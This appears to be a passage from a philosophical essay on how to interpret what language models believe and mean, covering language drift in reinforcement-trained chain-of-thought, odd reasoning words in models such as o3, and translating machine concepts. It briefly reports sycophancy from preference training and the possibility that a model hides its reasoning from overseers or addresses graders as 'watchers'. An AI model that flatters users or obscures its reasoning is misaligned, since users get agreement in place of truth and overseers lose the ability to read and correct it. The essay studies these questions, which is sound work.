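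Neither approach checks what the model is confident of. If a model uses "alive" for active things and consistently gives "Clouds are alive" 95%, that may be good evidence that it is confident clouds are active. A researcher who takes "alive" in its usual sense will wrongly report that the model is 95% confident clouds are living things.

### If the model called clouds alive

The main positions on belief in language models lead to different conclusions about a model that doesn't use a word the way we do. For example, a chatbot might answer yes whenever someone asks whether clouds are alive, but consistently deny that they grow, need food or can die.

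The computer scientist Murray Shanahan would be wary of saying that the model believes anything about clouds. He wrote in 2022, in a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, that a "bare-bones LLM" doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. On this view, the model's unusual use of "alive" is a fact about the text it produces, and we needn't choose between a false belief and a different meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's purpose doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, yet people have many true beliefs. Their reply shows that predicting text doesn't rule out having beliefs, though it leaves open whether a given model has them.

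The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to postpone that question. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has beliefs in the full sense. This avoids a dispute about minds, but the interpreter still has to decide what the chatbot means by the word, and so what it quasi-believes. Since the chatbot denies that clouds grow or feed, the more charitable interpretation is that it quasi-believes they are active.

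Schwitzgebel calls his account superficialism because it doesn't make belief depend on the mechanisms that produce a believer's dispositions. He doesn't require a single internal mark for truth, so a model could fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition and still believe that clouds are not living things. This chatbot has many of the dispositions that go with that belief but lacks an obvious one, since it says that clouds are alive. The most careful report would describe that mixture. If the chatbot turns out to use "alive" for everything active, its answer about clouds counts much less against its having the belief.

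Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the boldest position, that chatbots have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, since they answer questions, make suggestions and correct themselves. They also think that what a system's word means depends partly on outside facts, such as how the system came to use it. If such facts give the chatbot's "alive" its public meaning, the chatbot has a false belief about clouds, just as Burge's patient had one about his thigh. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, however, Cappelen and Dever think the standard theories of this kind are modelled too closely on humans to apply to machines unchanged. Cappelen and Dever could therefore accept that a machine's word has a different meaning from ours if the machine's history with the word supports that.

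One could try correcting the chatbot, as the doctor corrected the patient. Patrick Butlin thinks that chatbots can share our concepts, but only if they stop applying a concept to something when they learn that experts don't. But developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot that prints "You're right, clouds are not alive" may only be agreeing with the user. We would have better evidence that it defers to experts if it also stopped calling rivers and the wind alive, and if it kept to its answer when a user wrongly told it that biologists now count clouds as living things.

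## Models whose words or concepts have drifted from ours

Some people call the writing style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish". *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This is an odd way to say something ordinary, that only owners can merge, or add their changes to a shared program. Anyone who knows how programmers work can guess that "land" means "merge" here.

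It can be harder to tell what a model means in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because in some models the words may not keep their public meaning. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers points out that such reasoning is in a sense "pre-interpreted", since it comes in sentences of a natural language. Researchers seem to need no probe to interpret it, as long as the words mean what they ordinarily do.

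OpenAI's reasoning model o3 became known for scattering words like "disclaim" and "illusions" through its reasoning, sometimes several times in a row. The foreign words in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex are easier to understand. A comment under the online essay *The Unintelligibility is Ours* quotes Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, as finding that about 0.55% of the tokens in that reasoning were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. These words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and appeared more often when the model was stuck repeating itself.

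Context doesn't always settle what a word means, even when the rest of the sentence is readable. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) takes o3's word "watchers" to mean people who might be reading its reasoning. A comment under *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suggests that models may use the word for the grader, which is often a program. If so, a model that mentions watchers may not be expressing a belief about people.

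### Rewarding only the answer

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model tries a problem whose answer a program can check, and training makes whatever it wrote more likely if the answer was right. Sullivan and Koller explain why this leaves the words free to change. If *x* is the problem, *y* the right answer and *z* the reasoning, the model's expected reward is its probability of reaching *y*, added up over everything it might write first:

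π(*y* | *x*) = Σ π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

This sum does not depend on whether *z* is good English. A model that swapped "dog" and "cat" throughout its reasoning, and accounted for the swap when drawing its conclusions, would earn the same reward. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce written examples, including their reasoning, which limits how far its language can drift.

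Sullivan and Koller measure drift by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's probability in the first set and *q* is its probability in the second. They prove that drift away from human language has no upper limit under reinforcement learning but does have one under supervised fine-tuning, and that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach.

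The last result sounds as if models must abandon our meanings to become more capable, but the measure covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose that people who write a certain piece of reasoning go on to give the right answer 90% of the time. A model that writes the same reasoning and is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) ≈ 0.60.

If a model errs only once in a hundred million cases, its drift is about 1.52, and the figure keeps growing as errors become rarer. But the model may mean what people mean and make fewer mistakes. Sullivan and Koller respond by considering problems so hard that human reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. They argue that a model that wrote the same reasoning but answered correctly would be interpreting the reasoning differently. The model might instead be ignoring what it wrote.

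In their experiments, models drifted more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the task required something the model couldn't already do. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same problems also developed different ways of writing, so a dictionary compiled for one of the resulting models might be useless for another.

### The cost of the dog

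One of Sullivan and Koller's examples comes from a small model trained on school arithmetic problems. In its reasoning, the model confused the cost of a dog, which the problem didn't state, with the cost of grooming the dog. Sullivan and Koller describe this as a change in what the model's terms refer to.

Suppose a model is asked what a year of dog grooming costs at $30 for each monthly visit. It writes "The dog costs 30 dollars. 30 × 12 = 360" and answers $360. As with the woman who called a ketch a yawl, we have to work out both what the model believes and what it means. Perhaps it falsely believes that the dog's price was $30, or perhaps it uses "the dog costs" to mean "the grooming costs". The multiplication by 12 favours the second reading, because a dog is bought once, not every month. But the sentence may have had no effect on the answer, if the model would have answered $360 whatever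 it had written about the dog.

A researcher could tell these possibilities apart with a new problem and a false sentence. This time the family bought the dog for $500, grooming still costs $30 a month, and the model has to work out what they spent on both in the first year, which is $860. Before the model does any arithmetic, the researcher inserts "The dog costs 40 dollars" into its reasoning and lets the model continue.

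| How the model takes the inserted sentence | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| As the price of the dog | 40 + 12 × 30 | $400 |
| As the price of a grooming visit | 500 + 12 × 40 | $980 |
| It ignores or corrects the sentence | 500 + 12 × 30 | $860 |

If the model answered $980 here and made the corresponding mistake in many similar problems, that would be good evidence that it uses the words differently. We could then attribute to it the ordinary belief that, in the original problem, grooming costs $30. An answer of $400 would suggest that it understands the phrase as we do but wrote it carelessly the first time.

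### Shorthand, filler or a new sense

Some of the odd writing that models produce turns out to be human shorthand. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. As the reasoning goes on, the model drops verbs and spaces and shortens names, so that "Dog" becomes "Dg". This shorthand doesn't reliably save tokens. "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in shorthand but 89 with the full words. This suggests that the model was not developing a more efficient private language, even though its developers penalised long reasoning.

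The essay also describes a Chinese phrase that made no sense as written but sounded the same as one that did. People who type Chinese phonetically can easily pick the wrong character. A model doesn't type, so the best explanation is that it was imitating hurried notes in its training text. Its odd words were abbreviations or misspellings of ordinary words and kept their usual meanings, so an interpreter who credited the model with new concepts would have been wrong.

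The repeated words in o3's reasoning are harder to explain this way. 1a3orn lists six possible causes of such writing, which may also work together:

- The model gives words new senses because this helps it to reason.
- Training rewards useless words that happened to appear alongside good reasoning, much as an athlete might keep wearing the socks in which he once won.
- Filler pushes earlier text further back and helps the model to escape from a rut.
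- The model is hiding its reasoning from people.
- The words drift at random, with no benefit.
- Two learned habits conflict and produce a jumble.

The odd words have a meaning to translate under only some of these explanations. If "illusions" is filler, the model isn't expressing a belief by using it. 1a3orn doubts that the model uses the odd words to hide its reasoning, since at least some of them are no more frequent in tests where the model might expect people to check that reasoning.

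Removing the odd words should help to decide among the other explanations. If the model uses them in its reasoning, it should do much worse without them, and if they are leftovers, removing them should hardly matter. Sullivan and Koller report that a 2025 study by Jose removed illegible passages and performance fell considerably. They take this as a sign that the models could read the text. But a commenter on 1a3orn's post points out that a model may also do worse because the shortened text is unlike anything it saw in training. A better test would be to replace an odd word with its supposed translation. If "illusions" means "mistakes" in a passage, the model should do just as well with "mistakes", and worse with an unrelated word that is equally common in its reasoning.

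Commenters on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* disagree about whether the senses of a model's words drift unless developers intervene. One argues that they do, and says that o3 already used words in new senses before its safety training, while its long repetitions mostly appeared afterward. Another replies that hardly any models from other companies write like o3, even though some are more capable. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because companies rarely say how they trained the reasoning that the public sees.

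### When the words have no settled public meaning

In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, an online forum whose participants are all AI agents. New words catch on there. At least 521 agents used "crustafarian", a word for followers of a religion that agents had founded on the forum.

The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. From one week to the next, a word's numbers shifted by an average of 0.226 on MoltBook and 0.120 on Reddit, a human forum. They also checked whether the 25 words with the most similar numbers to each word stayed the same in successive weeks, on a scale where 1 means that all of them did. MoltBook scored 0.268 and Reddit 0.384. Usage on Reddit has had years to settle, while the eight weeks of data covered MoltBook's whole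 existence.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a human community remembers how it has used a word, whereas conversations on MoltBook leave the underlying models unchanged. If so, the shifts probably reflect what the agents were discussing rather than a change in any model's concepts, just as "bank" would acquire new neighbours if a forum moved from money to rivers. But the study raises a problem for interpreting an agent's new word by its public meaning, because many agents may repeat the word before there is any stable usage to defer to.

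*Thinking Without Words* (2026) went further, training models to reason in vocabularies of 2 to 512 made-up tokens. These had no meaning to begin with, so nobody is likely to misread them as English. With the larger vocabularies, reinforcement learning left the models using a few tokens very often and many hardly at all. The researchers think this suggests that the models reuse certain tokens for concepts that come up often. This is weak evidence, because text typed at random also produces a few common strings and many rare ones.

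### Translating by what a listener comes to believe

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed a way to translate the lists of numbers that pairs of artificial agents had learned to send each other in order to cooperate. In one task, the agents drove cars and had to avoid colliding, although neither could see the other. The researchers took a machine's message and a human sentence to mean the same thing if they led a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

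These beliefs can be estimated without asking anybody what a message means. If an agent was waiting on 80% of the occasions when it sent a certain signal, a well-informed listener who receives the signal should be 80% confident that it is waiting. Records of people doing the same task provide the corresponding figures for their sentences. The best translation of a signal *z* is then the sentence *w* for which the average value of

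D(belief after *z* ‖ belief after *w*)

is lowest, where D is KL divergence and the average is over situations the listener might be in.

Suppose two cars meet at a junction, where people say either "After you" or "I'm going". A listener who hears "After you" is 90% confident that the other car is waiting, and one who hears "I'm going" is only 10% confident. The agents use two signals, A and B.

| Signal | Listener's confidence that the other car is waiting | Distance from "After you" | Distance from "I'm going" |
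|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| B | 25% | 1.19 | 0.09 |

A therefore translates as "After you" and B as "I'm going". For example, A's distance from "After you" is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04.

The method solves part of the problem Quine's translator faces by using the speaker's actual situation, which the researchers can look up. It also lets them detect poor translations. For example, a third signal that left a listener 50% confident would be 0.51 from both sentences, so neither would be a good translation. But the researchers have to decide in advance which facts the beliefs are about. If they record only whether a car is waiting, they will translate A as "After you" even if the agents send it only when a pedestrian is crossing. Messages that always produce the same recorded belief could also express different concepts, such as "has a heart" and "has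 kidneys".

In a chain of thought, the listener is the model as it continues to write. The test with the false sentence about the dog applies the same idea. We see what the model concludes from "The dog costs 40 dollars" and then look for an English sentence from which we would conclude the same thing.

### Making up a word

If no sentence comes close, we can add a word to our language. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They think people and machines divide up the world differently, and new words would let each learn the other's concepts. The words should be specific enough to be informative but not too detailed to use.

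Researchers have taught a model new words that each stand for a property of its answers. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and collect examples of answers that do and don't have the property. They then adjust only the numbers that represent the word until requests containing it produce answers with that property. One word controlled the length of answers, and another made them more varied.

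Because the network doesn't change, the word can only draw on distinctions the model can already make. But even if using the word gets the right answers from the model, we may not understand the word. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, illustrate this with an invented word, "gloobish", for some feature that an AI system detects. We could define it as "having the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". That definition is easy to give, but it doesn't describe the feature. A patient told that his X-ray was gloobish would learn only that a light had flashed.

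They would prefer "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, as "elm" stands for elms even when the speaker defers to foresters. It is unclear whether we can defer to a machine in that way, because deferring to someone may involve thinking they know more than we do, and the machine may not know anything.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

People can better understand a machine's concept by studying examples of it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025) with AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, so it might use concepts that human players lack.

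The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept only those that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new only if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games. It counted as teachable only if training on positions that illustrated it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in other positions involving the same concept.

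Four top grandmasters then took part. Each of them:

1. chose moves in positions that illustrated several of the concepts;
2. studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions;
3. chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four did better in the last step than in the first. Nobody had given them a definition or name for any of the concepts, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

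With only four players, practice and luck may account for some of the improvement. Even if they don't, a grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may be using a different idea that leads to the same move, just as Quine's "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit the same occasions. Testing the players on more positions, where the rival ideas lead to different moves, would help narrow down which idea they are using. The result is still encouraging. Carey thinks that an adult can learn to use a child's untranslatable word without having an equivalent of her own, and the grandmasters may have done something similar without having a word to learn.

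### Could a machine's content be alien to us?

AlphaZero's concepts are at least about chess. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why people in a certain town are dying younger. It identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease, in which case we only need to name it. But it may also cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have, and then we wouldn't know what kind of thing to look for.

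They call such content alien, and argue that a system could express it in familiar words. A program that prints "Lucie is high risk" may not mean that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, had already asked what makes a computer's output mean anything. In their example, a network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. The network's calculations don't explain why 550 is a credit score. Its training explains more, because its developers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of people. With other training, the same network might have predicted people's favourite films.

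The facts that determine what a machine's words mean may also be alien. For our words, they may be a speaker's intentions, the history of a name or the usage of experts. Cappelen and Dever suggest that for GPT-3, an early language model, they might partly be how a web archive collected its training text. They admit that not just any fact will do. If Alex says that the quartz in his pet rock makes the rock mean that it is snowing, he owes us an explanation of why quartz should matter. They compare this to asking what would count as a recession among creatures without money. A fall in bartering could count, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, but everyone needing a haircut could not. Similarly, whatever determines what a machine's words mean has to make sense of how we use content, such as to explain what the machine does and when it goes wrong.

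Davidson would object to the most extreme version of this. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* argues that we can't make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. Any evidence that nobody could interpret something is also evidence that it isn't speaking. If an interpreter can never apply charity to it, because she can't connect what it says or does with its circumstances, she has as much reason to conclude that it has no beliefs as that its beliefs are utterly unlike hers.

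Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, we might recognise that a creature is sorting objects intelligently, guided by beliefs and desires, and still find that none of our categories match its own. Second, interpretation as Davidson describes it requires beliefs, desires or rational action, and a machine could have content without any of these.

The first reply is right, but Davidson can accept most of it. We recognise the sorting as intelligent only because we can interpret much of what surrounds it, such as which objects the creature is looking at and what it does with each pile. There is then only part of its language that we can't translate, as with Eliza's "not alive", and we may learn the rest from examples. The second reply supports the possibility of alien content but not of alien beliefs, since a machine's output could have meaning without the machine believing it.

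Cappelen and Dever's hardest case is a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own maps. It gives up ordinary geometry and mixes distance with time and politics, until people can no longer recognise them as maps. If delivery vans following these maps still arrived on time, that would be some reason to think the maps represent something about the town. Researchers could then alter one mark at a time and record which vans went astray, much as others altered a single square in the Othello network. If they learned to predict the effects, they would have begun to interpret the maps, and Davidson would not object to saying that the maps had content. If no change had an effect they could connect with the town, they would need another explanation for the vans' success.
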